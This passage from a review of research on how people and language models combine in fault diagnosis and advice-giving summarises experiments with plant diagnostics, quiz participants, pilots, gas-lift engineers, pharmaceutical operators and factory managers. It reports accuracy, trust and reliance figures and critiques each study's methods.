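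The diagnostic tool, a statistical classifier trained on other runs, diagnosed 125 of the 150 runs correctly. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw a numerical summary of each run and chose one of the six conditions. Each model diagnosed every run twice without the tool's diagnosis, using the same prompt, and once with it. The repeat measured how often a model changed its answer without new information.

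The models were right in 64.7 percent of cases on their own and in 77.4 percent when they saw the tool's diagnosis. The tool alone was right in 83.3 percent, 5.9 percentage points more than the models with its diagnosis, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 12 points. The table divides the 1,050 cases (seven models on 150 runs) by whether the model's initial answer and the tool's diagnosis were right.

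| Who was right beforehand | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the tool | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The tool was right in 875 cases. The models also gave the correct diagnosis in 726 of these but missed it in the other 149, or 17 percent. In most of those 149 cases, the model had made an error on its own and then stuck to it. Where the tool was wrong, the models gave the correct diagnosis in 87 of 175 cases.

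Some models responded to the tool in opposite ways, which the averages do not show. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of the 58 corrections the tool offered, but kept only 3 of its 12 correct diagnoses when the tool was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct diagnoses but accepted none of the 15 corrections it was offered. Although the same company makes both models, an operator who had learned to work with one would have the wrong expectations of the other.

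Simple remedies did not help. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not defer to either, they gave up fewer of their own right answers (6 instead of 15) but missed more of the tool's corrections (161 instead of 140). Adding a reminder of their own earlier diagnosis raised the missed corrections to 215. Kim also ran four models with more computation for reasoning. They became 5 points more accurate alone but only about 2 points more accurate with the tool, and the second gain could be due to chance.

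In another experiment, the models followed advice too readily. Kim gave them vibration data from bearings and a sentence saying that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a particular fault. When the suspicion was false, the models abandoned a correct diagnosis in 34 percent of cases on average, after accounting for how often they changed their answers on a plain repeat. The figure fell to about 10 percent when the data included the vibration frequencies that each fault should produce. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem had no such benefit, so the frequencies may have helped because they added physical information.

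Kim also compared models with tools on two other sets of bearing data. Combining model and tool was clearly better than using the stronger of the two alone in one of 22 comparisons and clearly worse in three. The other 18 were inconclusive. In a small check on data from a real semiconductor machine, false advice overturned 6 of 23 correct diagnoses.

The prompt in the chemical-plant test described the tool's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have encouraged the models to ignore it. Kim also chose the tool partly because it made enough errors to study, and a better tool would leave a model less room to improve on it. The 17 percent is therefore not a forecast for a working plant. A plant that lets a language model overrule a proven tool should still test the combination against the tool alone, because in this test the combination would have looked like a success if compared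 only with the unaided model.

### Argonne's division of labor

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in which a physics-based program, PRO-AID, diagnoses faults and a language model explains the diagnosis. PRO-AID puts sensor readings into physical equations, such as one that balances the heat entering and leaving a component. In a healthy plant, the two sides of each equation agree, apart from noise. A fault makes the two sides disagree in some equations but not others, and the pattern points to the fault.

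A second program, the symbolic engine, stores the links between equations, sensors and faults. It selects the facts relevant to the current diagnosis, computes statistics on the sensor readings and passes both to the language model, GPT-4. The model writes the explanation and answers the operator's questions.

The engineers demonstrated the system on a test loop of liquid sodium by adding 10 degrees Celsius to one temperature sensor's output. About a minute later, five equations no longer balanced, a pattern that fitted only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 named the right sensor and explained that the other faults would have unbalanced different equations.

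This design should prevent the main error in Kim's experiment, because the language model has no diagnosis of its own to substitute. If the models in that experiment had always kept the tool's diagnosis, they would have avoided 149 errors and lost 87 correct answers, a net gain of 62 correct answers. The design also reduces invented facts, because the engine gives the model the plant's data.

PRO-AID can still be wrong if its equations fit the plant badly or if the fault is not on its list, and the language model will then explain a wrong diagnosis fluently. The model can also misdescribe a correct diagnosis. Dave and colleagues describe how the engine controls the language model's input but no check on its output, and operators can ask the model anything.

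In one of their examples, GPT-4 cited a rise in the variability of a faulty sensor's readings and a fall in a measure called spectral entropy as signs of a fault. It reported the same two changes for a healthy sensor and concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were right, and other statistics differed between the sensors, but an operator could not have learned from these explanations how to tell a good sensor from a bad one.

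A press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* says that the symbolic engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations". The paper reports one artificial fault and no error rate, which is far too little to support that claim.

Other designers let the language model make the final diagnosis. In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture Integrating Probabilistic Models* (2025), the model receives a rule-based diagnosis as a hypothesis and examines charts of the data before deciding. The system bases its confidence on how many of the model's repeated answers agree. Kim's models lost correct diagnoses in a similar arrangement. Like the Idaho method, this system would also give high confidence to an error that the model repeats.

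### Older automation surprised its operators too

MCAS confused pilots, and interlocks can confuse plant operators, but an engineer with the design documents could have worked out in advance what MCAS or an interlock would do with a given set of readings. Nobody can do this for a language model. Rabanser and colleagues point out that regulators require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and that analysts model thousands of ways in which a nuclear reactor can fail. However, this is the standard for safety equipment, and many older diagnostic aids never met it.

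Several of the measured weaknesses of language models differ only in degree from those of older automation. The diagnostic aid in the Berlin experiments displayed right and wrong diagnoses the same way, so its operators had no warning of errors either. Manufacturers also updated older control software, though less often. Variation between identical runs is new to most operators, but engineers can largely remove it by keeping the model, the hardware and the order of the arithmetic constant.

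An operator's own words can influence a language model's diagnosis. Older aids read only the sensors, so their agreement with an operator's suspicion was independent evidence. Suppose a suspicion is right half the time, and an independent aid confirms 90 percent of right suspicions and 2 percent of wrong ones. After a confirmation, the suspicion is 98 percent likely to be right. If the operator tells a language model the suspicion first, and the model still confirms 90 percent of right suspicions but also a third of wrong ones, about as often as Kim's models gave way to the engineer, the figure drops to 73 percent. Operators can avoid much of this drop by asking for a diagnosis before they mention their own.

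A rule-based aid can explain a diagnosis by displaying the rule that produced it, whereas a language model's explanation is another piece of generated text. Aids that learned from data had already weakened the link between an explanation and what produced the diagnosis before language models arrived. Argonne's design keeps that link for the diagnosis itself, because an engineer can check PRO-AID's equations without relying on the language model's account of them.

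## Experiments in which the public takes advice from language models

People who take advice from a language model usually have only its answer and some accompanying text to judge it by. Researchers have tested how well members of the public judge these answers, mostly with quiz questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Explanations and expressions of doubt clearly change how much people believe an answer, but they help people tell right answers from wrong ones much less often, and mainly when people have some way to check.

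### Confidence in the model's answers

A language model assigns a probability to each word it could write next, so researchers can calculate how much more probability it gives its answer than the alternatives. Chat users don't see this figure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer without it. They had 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimate the chance that each answer was right.

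In one experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. People averaged 0.59 or 0.60 with each model, while the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

This gap matters to anyone who has time to check only some answers. Suppose an advisor is wrong one time in ten, and its user checks the 20 percent of answers that seem least trustworthy. Checking the same number at random would catch 20 percent of the errors. If the ratings follow bell curves, a user with a score of 0.59 would catch about 29 percent, and a user who could see probabilities that score 0.75 would catch about 49 percent.

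People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers chose questions to get answers with a wide range of probabilities, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who expected a model to perform as well as usual would have been too optimistic.

In another experiment, the other 179 people read explanations that came in three lengths and contained phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words, but the difference was not reliable.

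Different people saw the same answer with different wordings, so the wording was unrelated to the model's probability. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the probability. In these, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the answers they then chose were no more accurate, just as confidence labels on a conventional aid had not made students more accurate.

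Most participants had no better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A warning of low confidence is most useful to someone who can act on it, such as an operator who can look up a valve's recorded position.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and most participants also saw answers from an invented search engine, with links to sources. Half of these answers were wrong. The researchers had adapted them from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot.

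For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and for others, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers with no expression of doubt | 81% | 64% |
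| "I'm not sure, but" on half of the answers | 75% | 73% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half of the answers | 78% | 68% |

Expressing doubt in the first person clearly made people more accurate, while the gain from impersonal wording could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate. They relied on their own internet search for 93 percent of their answers, compared with 19 percent for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt.

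The system's poor accuracy helps explain why people did better without it. Seeing the system's plain answer raised people's accuracy from 78 to 89 percent when the answer was right, but lowered it from 65 to 33 percent when the answer was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, it would have to be right about three times in four before it improved their overall accuracy.

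The researchers added expressions of doubt to right and wrong answers equally often, so people could not use the wording to tell which answers to reject. The expressions of doubt probably helped by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people used an internet search for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others.

The system's expressions of doubt also led people to reject some right answers, a form of under-reliance. When the system was right, the first-person wording ("I'm not sure") lowered people's accuracy from 92 to 89 percent, and the impersonal wording lowered it from 95 to 83 percent. When the system was wrong, the first-person wording raised accuracy from 44 to 52 percent, and the impersonal wording raised it from 33 to 48 percent.

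This drawback would matter more with a more accurate system. Suppose a system that is right 90 percent of the time added the impersonal wording to its answers at random. On these figures, people would lose about 10.5 correct answers in every 100 and gain only 1.5. With the first-person wording, they would lose 2.7 and gain 0.8. An accurate advisor therefore has to reserve expressions of doubt for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

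### Marking the doubtful parts

An answer may contain several claims, some of them much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to display where the doubt lies. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some people saw only the answers. Others also saw one of these displays:

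- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each
- the text of the answer, with uncertain words shaded in red

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Shading the words led people to agree with the model more often. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked outside sources less, perhaps because they studied the diagram instead. Similarly, people in the calculator experiment by Loft and colleagues checked less when the display was more transparent. In a plant, the diagram would be a poor substitute for outside sources, because the model produces both the answer and the scores in the diagram.

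The displays differed in how they measured uncertainty as well as in how much detail they showed. The shading used the probability of each word, which can be low even for a true statement if the model could have phrased it in several ways. For the single score and the diagram, the researchers asked the model how uncertain it was. The experiment therefore compares three practical designs and cannot isolate the effect of detail.

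Color-coding an answer by accuracy can also raise people's trust in a system, even when about half the answer is wrong. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 208 people. In one, 104 IBM employees read an answer about the films Beyoncé had starred in, next to a source text they were to treat as correct. The researchers had written the answer and made about half of it wrong. They scored each part by hand for how well it matched the source, and tested several ways to display the scores on a scale from red to green.

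People preferred the design that colored every phrase. They rated the answer as easier to check with the colors, and they trusted the system more. The added trust may have been reasonable, since the scores were accurate and drew attention to the errors. But the researchers collected only ratings and preferences, so we can't tell from this study whether the colors helped people find errors. Participants also always saw the plain version first. A real scoring program would make mistakes, and a false statement in green might be harder to doubt than one with no color.

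### Do written reasons help people catch errors?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared, in one experiment, several kinds of written reasons that language models give for their answers. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school. They judged whether each of eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam was correct, and four were. The researchers chose people who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment.

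One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning text the model wrote before answering, and a third group saw a summary of that text. For the remaining groups, a second model wrote either an argument for the answer or arguments for and against it. The last column of the table gives sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity |
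|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and had no effect on acceptance of wrong ones. People who read it told right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who saw both sides, but were more inclined to accept answers.

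Showing operators arguments on both sides may still be better, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 47 and 54 percent could easily be due to chance. All of these sensitivities are also low, whereas people in the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues reached a sensitivity of about 2.2 when they could compare the aid's reason with messages from a commander.

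The full reasoning text may have helped because it is sometimes visibly confused. In 44 percent of cases, participants said the text did not help them understand how the model had reached its answer. They then usually rejected the answer, and 67 percent of their judgments were correct. When they found the text helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and only 56 percent of their judgments were correct. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the reasoning, which could hide such confusion.

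A language model's explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, 60 percent of which were right. People who saw only the answers accepted 63 percent of the right ones, and found the right answer 28 percent of the time when the model was wrong. People who also saw the model's explanations accepted 89 percent of the right answers, and found the right answer 48 percent of the time when the model was wrong. The explanations raised overall accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, above the model's own 60 percent. Explanations by human experts raised it only to 55.5 percent.

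About two-thirds of the gain from the model's explanations came from accepting right answers, and the rest from correcting wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy. This is probably a copying mistake, so the evidence on error correction is less certain than it looks.

The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people completed a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then an explanation, either in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when they saw the answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment with 100 people, those who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16 percent of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with an AI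 aid, although the differences between these groups could be due to chance.

In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offered a likely reason for this contrast. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), they argued that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, because the explanations do not let the person verify the answer. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so the reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A description of a pattern is harder to check against the picture, and participants in the exam experiment could rarely check the physics or mathematics.

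The results fit this argument but do not prove it, because the verbal and visual puzzle experiments also used different models. A better test would keep the questions and answers the same and vary only how easily people could check the explanation.

People often don't check an answer even when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations with links to sources reduced over-reliance, although few people looked at the linked evidence. In the medical experiment, participants opened a link for about a third of the answers but said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant wrote that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

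### Trust after an early error

A language model that makes a mistake early may lose its user's trust for some time. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, tested three ways to restore trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, and a way to give feedback. In their experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 68 people each had one of these remedies and saw a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, they rated their trust in the model and the reliability of the answer.

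Trust fell immediately and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, with each correct answer adding less than the one before. Trust recovered much more slowly than the ratings of reliability, and participants' comments showed lasting distrust.

No remedy worked better than the others. Every participant received one, so the experiment cannot show whether they all helped equally or none helped. With only about 23 people per remedy, it could also have missed a moderate difference between remedies.

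Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but 17 more trivia questions are too few to show that. Some lasting caution is also justified. By a common rule of thumb, someone who has seen 19 right answers and one wrong one should expect the next to be right with a probability of about 91 percent. In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis were better at catching a later one, even though their trust had recovered by then. A designer who tries to restore trust quickly should therefore test whether people also become less careful.

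### Advice that adapts to trust

An advisor could also adapt its explanations to its user's current level of trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 two-option science questions, each first alone and then with an assistant's advice. After each question, people learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. They were more likely to accept wrong advice when they had just reported high trust, and to reject right advice when they had just reported low trust.

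Srinivasan and Thomason found a correlation between trust and accepting advice of between 0.80 and 0.95, far above the average of about 0.15 in Patton's collection of older studies. Their figure is probably higher mainly because they averaged over many people at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individuals.

The adaptive assistant added a reason for its answer when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation (reasons the answer might be wrong) when trust was above 8. The researchers developed this method with a simulated assistant, then tested it with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. The table includes only cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's.

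| Trust before the question | Measure | Ordinary advice | Adaptive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 or below 5 | Final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Counter-explanations could also lead highly trusting people to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason do not report this under-reliance separately for LLaMA. In the experiments with a simulated assistant, counter-explanations given when trust was high reduced the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance by 19 to 36 percent. Any increase in rejected good advice was therefore smaller than the reduction in accepted bad advice.

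Giving the same explanations on every question worked less well. When the simulated assistant was overconfident, counter-explanations on every question left highly trusting people worse off than no explanations. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so counter-explanations may work partly by slowing people down.

This method would be hard to use in a control room because it needs a trust rating after every question, and operators may wait days to learn whether advice was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but their programs were poor at detecting when trust was high or low.

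The method also responds to the level of trust, whether or not that trust is justified. An operator who rightly distrusts an advisor during a rare upset would receive arguments for its diagnosis. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to avoid this by comparing an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. The chatbot's rules prescribed explanations for users who trusted it too much, but in 15 trial sessions it was corrections that narrowed the gap between the two estimates, in all six cases where the researchers observed corrections. However, an observer entered the evidence of trustworthiness by hand, so the gap could have narrowed because the observer rated the chatbot more highly, without any change in the user's trust.

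### From quizzes to equipment

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, describes an experiment closer to plant work. Eighteen people operated a laboratory installation with pumps, sensors and six vessels for mixing liquids. Through a headset, they saw the equipment, a chat window and a correct manual. The language-model assistant in the chat gave some wrong but plausible instructions in the first of three tasks, and only correct ones afterwards. To find the errors, participants had to think critically about the instructions or compare them with the manual.

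People with higher trust in the assistant over-relied on it more often and performed worse, and their eye movements showed that they checked less. Trust fell after the task with errors and then levelled off, although the assistant made no more mistakes. With 18 people, the correlations with trust are imprecise, and they don't show that trust caused people to check less. But they suggest that a correct manual in view is not enough to protect people who trust the assistant from its mistakes.

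Quizzes are most useful for comparing ways to present the same advice, because researchers can hold the questions and answers constant and assign people to displays at random. They are poor predictors of how often operators would accept a wrong diagnosis. In most of these experiments, about 30 to 50 percent of the answers were wrong, an error rate few plants would accept in an advisor. People in the vehicle experiments rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations when the aid was usually right, so operators might be less alert than quiz participants.

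The low stakes may have the opposite effect. Participants in the exam experiment could earn at most two dollars for good judgment, while an operator's mistake might damage a turbine. Higher stakes made people more careful in the calculator experiment, but nobody has measured whether this would offset the effect of a more reliable advisor.

How closely a quiz resembles an operator's work also depends on how familiar the upset is and how much time the operator has. Someone judging an answer to a physics problem they can't solve is in a similar position to an operator facing an unfamiliar upset with no time to investigate. In a slower and more familiar upset, the operator can consult instruments and colleagues, so the medical experiment with internet access is a closer match. Its participants searched less once they had an answer, and so lost much of the benefit of other sources.

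*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted errors in a model's replies and recorded how people worked. People who relied on the model too much kept returning to its replies throughout the task. People who relied less on the model read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently once they had verified a reply. Instructors could look for these signs in a simulator, but they would need to confirm that the signs predict errors by trained operators, who may return to a reply to compare it with the plant.

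## Experiments with pilots, engineers and plant staff

Few researchers have tested a language model's advice on people who know the work. The published experiments cover pilots, people with varying expertise in a technical diagnosis, manufacturing managers, and operators at a pharmaceutical company. Most of the pilots stopped using a chat assistant that had not helped them. Two kept using it, received a wrong answer that agreed with what most pilots believe, and crashed in the simulator. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether professionals check an advisor's answers less as they get used to it.

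### Two take-offs from a mountain airport

Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Study*, had 23 pilots fly two simulated take-offs based on real accidents. Eleven could type or speak questions to a chat assistant built on the language model Claude 3 Opus. The assistant could search aircraft manuals, flying videos and documents about runways and airspace. The others had LISA, an alerting system the researchers had developed. LISA uses rules and machine learning to compare the state of the aircraft with past accidents, and gives short warnings without being asked. The pilots did not know which system the researchers wanted to test.

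The simulated flights left from Telluride, Colorado, at 39 degrees Celsius in a fully loaded Beech G36, a light propeller aircraft. Hot mountain air is thin, so the aircraft could barely climb. Before flying, pilots could plan for as long as they liked, using the aircraft's handbook, the web and an ordinary version of Claude.

On the first flight, the engine partly failed. The sign was a tachometer reading of about 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700. Pilots passed only if they abandoned the take-off.

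On the second flight, the engine was sound, but pilots could still make several mistakes. The wind favored runway 09, but runway 27 was safer because 09 slopes slightly uphill and leads into a canyon. According to the 419-page handbook, the plane should take off with the flaps up, whereas most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended. A pilot who pulled the nose up to climb faster would lose speed and eventually stall. Pilots had two attempts and passed if they reached 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains.

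| Flight | Passed with the chat assistant | Passed with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 0 of 11 | 80% |
| Mountain take-off | 4 of 11 | All |

The figure for LISA is 80 percent, but 80 percent of 12 pilots is not a whole number. The researchers left out pilots who refused to fly in such conditions, so the figure may be 8 out of 10. Either way, a gap as large as the one on the second flight would occur by chance less than once in 200 times.

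Nine of the 11 pilots with the chat assistant did not use it on the second flight. The other two asked it about flaps, and it gave them the rule for training aircraft, which was wrong for the G36. Both crashed. Arnold and colleagues write in their summary that the assistant "led directly to two crashes". Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that the wrong advice contributed to the pilots' loss of control. Five of the nine pilots who did not ask also crashed, so even if the advice had made no difference, there would have been a 38 percent chance that two pilots picked at random from the 11 both crashed.

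The better evidence concerns how the advice could have caused harm. Extended flaps reduced the aircraft's performance when it had none to spare. Most pilots already believed that some flap was right, and the answer would have reassured a pilot who had doubts. People usually take agreement from a second source as evidence, but here the model and the pilots were probably making the same mistake because both had learned mostly from training aircraft.

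Newer models also make this kind of error. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, against the handbook for the particular aircraft. The models made mistakes where general aviation knowledge differed from that aircraft's requirements, and they left out steps on some runs.

LISA and the chat assistant differed in much more than the software behind them, so LISA's success does not show that language models make bad cockpit advisors. LISA received live flight data, while the chat assistant's instructions described only the aircraft and the airports, so it could not detect the low engine speed. A pilot who thought to ask whether 2,500 revolutions was normal would already have been close to finding the fault. An advisor that only answers questions offers little protection against problems the operator has not noticed, which lead to omission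 errors. A fairer comparison would give a language model the same flight data and let it issue warnings too.

Arnold and colleagues also built LISA, the winning aid, and chose the accidents on which to test it. LISA draws on accident reports, and both test flights came from such reports, so the test suited it well. Both flights were dangerous, so the experiment cannot show how often LISA would give false warnings on ordinary flights. Pilots who heard several false warnings a week might start to ignore the true ones.

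The researchers attribute the pilots' rejection of the chat assistant to frustration and lost trust, and many pilots complained that it was wordy. Pilots may also have felt they needed less help, because the researchers had just told everyone what had gone wrong on the first flight, or they may have had too little time for conversation during take-off. Given the flap advice, not using the assistant may have been the better choice.

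The pilots' ratings were a poor guide to the quality of the two aids. Their opinions tended to reflect how well their own flights had gone. One pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, then gave it the lowest score and blamed it for not preventing the accidents. A few pilots gave the chat assistant a middling score because they had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers.

Other groups have tested language models with pilots. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an advisory tool and an initial evaluation in which professional pilots considered whether its recommendations were relevant. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a cockpit guidance system tested with novices and experts.

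### The style of the advice

An advisor's wording may affect trust as much as its accuracy does. Momoh studied this in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A Systems Approach to Redesigning Human-AI Interactions in Gaslift Operations* (2025), using a fault in a gas-lift system, which raises oil from a weak well by injecting gas to lighten the column of liquid. The 131 participants, at five levels of expertise, each read a diagnosis from one of four versions of a language model, which differed in tone, confidence and accuracy. They rated their trust after each of five steps and explained their ratings.

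Trust differed between the four versions and between levels of expertise. Accuracy, clear writing, citations and a confidence score were associated with higher trust. In their explanations, experts wrote more about whether the diagnosis was technically valid, while less experienced people wrote more about whether it was clear and gave enough information.

Accuracy therefore seems to have affected trust, but we cannot tell from the experiment how closely trust followed it. Even if tone, confidence and accuracy each had only two settings, there would be eight combinations, and the experiment had only four versions. If an accurate version was also more confident, for example, either quality could explain why people trusted it. A cleaner test would present right and wrong diagnoses in exactly the same style.

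Momoh found no evidence that the effect of the version on trust depended on expertise, although the experts' explanations suggest that they would be better at rejecting a fluent but wrong diagnosis. If they were, the gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate versions should have been wider among experts than among beginners. With four versions and five levels of expertise, each combination had only six or seven people, so the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

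Momoh recommends that advisors display their confidence, link to their sources and adapt explanations to the user's expertise. These changes would probably raise trust, but whether they would improve decisions depends on how informative they are. A confidence score is useful only if it is lower for wrong answers. With some language models it is, but with others it hardly differs between right and wrong answers. Links protect only the people who open them, and members of the public often do not.

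Style made less difference in an experiment with working operators. *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes a May 2025 study in which expert operators from a pharmaceutical manufacturer carried out maintenance tasks with a voice assistant. The assistant gave step-by-step instructions, speaking either like a friendly, experienced colleague or as if it were the machine under repair, in short commands.

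The operators' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two characters, and neither character caused a task to fail. Vasiliu and Guarese do not give the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the study might have missed. The gas-lift results may have been different partly because Momoh's versions varied in accuracy as well as style, while both characters here gave the same kind of correct, predefined instructions.

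The operators' comments did differ. They called the colleague calm and supportive, and the machine cold or even aggressive. They also seemed to question the machine more, and one participant became angry and defiant. Vasiliu and Guarese suggest that a slightly less friendly assistant might be useful because it could make people stop and think. But operators may refuse to use an assistant they dislike. Some of the more experienced operators preferred short instructions anyway, especially for familiar tasks.

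The researchers also gave each operator a "secure password" at the start of every task, and the assistant later asked for it. Nearly everyone said it aloud, although nobody had told them whether they should. Vasiliu and Guarese interpret this as trust in a tool the company had approved. The evidence is weak because the password protected nothing and people in an experiment tend to do what the equipment asks. But operators may judge a new advisor partly by who installed it, before they have seen any of its answers, which Lee and See would call trust based on purpose.

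### Managers with a chat window or a dashboard

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared a chat assistant built on GPT-4o with a dashboard of the charts and tables that most factories already use. The researchers recruited 134 managers online from manufacturing and related industries. About half used the assistant and the rest used the dashboard. Both groups had access to the same simulated year of machine readings, alarms and maintenance records.

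Everyone did three tasks, from easiest to hardest. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption. In the later tasks, they had to combine more pieces of information before deciding. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the average accuracy score, out of 100, and the average time.

| Task | Score with chat | Score with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
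| Easiest | 93 | 86 | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87 | 83 | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47 | 50 | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Managers with the chat assistant were clearly faster on the easiest task. They were slower on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance. Neither tool was more accurate overall. The accuracy gap on the easiest task is uncertain, because Figliè and colleagues estimate it at 2 to 13 points in their results but later write that no single task showed a reliable difference. Their claim that any advantage of the chat assistant shrank between the easiest and the hardest task is better supported.

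People also found the chat assistant less demanding. The difference in reported workload was largest on the easiest task and less than half as large on the hardest. By the researchers' estimates, workload was still lower with the chat assistant on the hardest task, although they write that the difference disappeared as the tasks became more complex.

Figliè and colleagues explain these results by how the two tools present information. A chat user can ask for a single fact in one sentence, whereas a dashboard user first has to find the right chart. When a decision depends on many facts, the dashboard keeps them all in view, while the chat user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. This explanation fits the team's earlier study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), in which 20 participants, mostly computer-science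 students, used both tools and said the chat was more direct and the dashboard was better for an overview and for checking.

Practice is another possible explanation. The hardest task always came last, which gave dashboard users time to learn where everything was. The researchers kept the order fixed because each task built on the one before, and they acknowledge that this makes the effects of difficulty and experience hard to separate. If practice is the main reason, a manager who uses a dashboard every day might gain little from a chat assistant even for simple questions.

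The managers did not want to depend on the chat assistant alone. After each task, they rated how likely they would be to make a decision based only on what their tool had told them, and the chat and dashboard groups gave similar ratings. The chat group was more willing to rely on its tool after checking with another analytical tool. These ratings measure intentions, which may not match behavior. In the medical experiment with members of the public, participants reported using linked sources about twice as often as they actually opened them.

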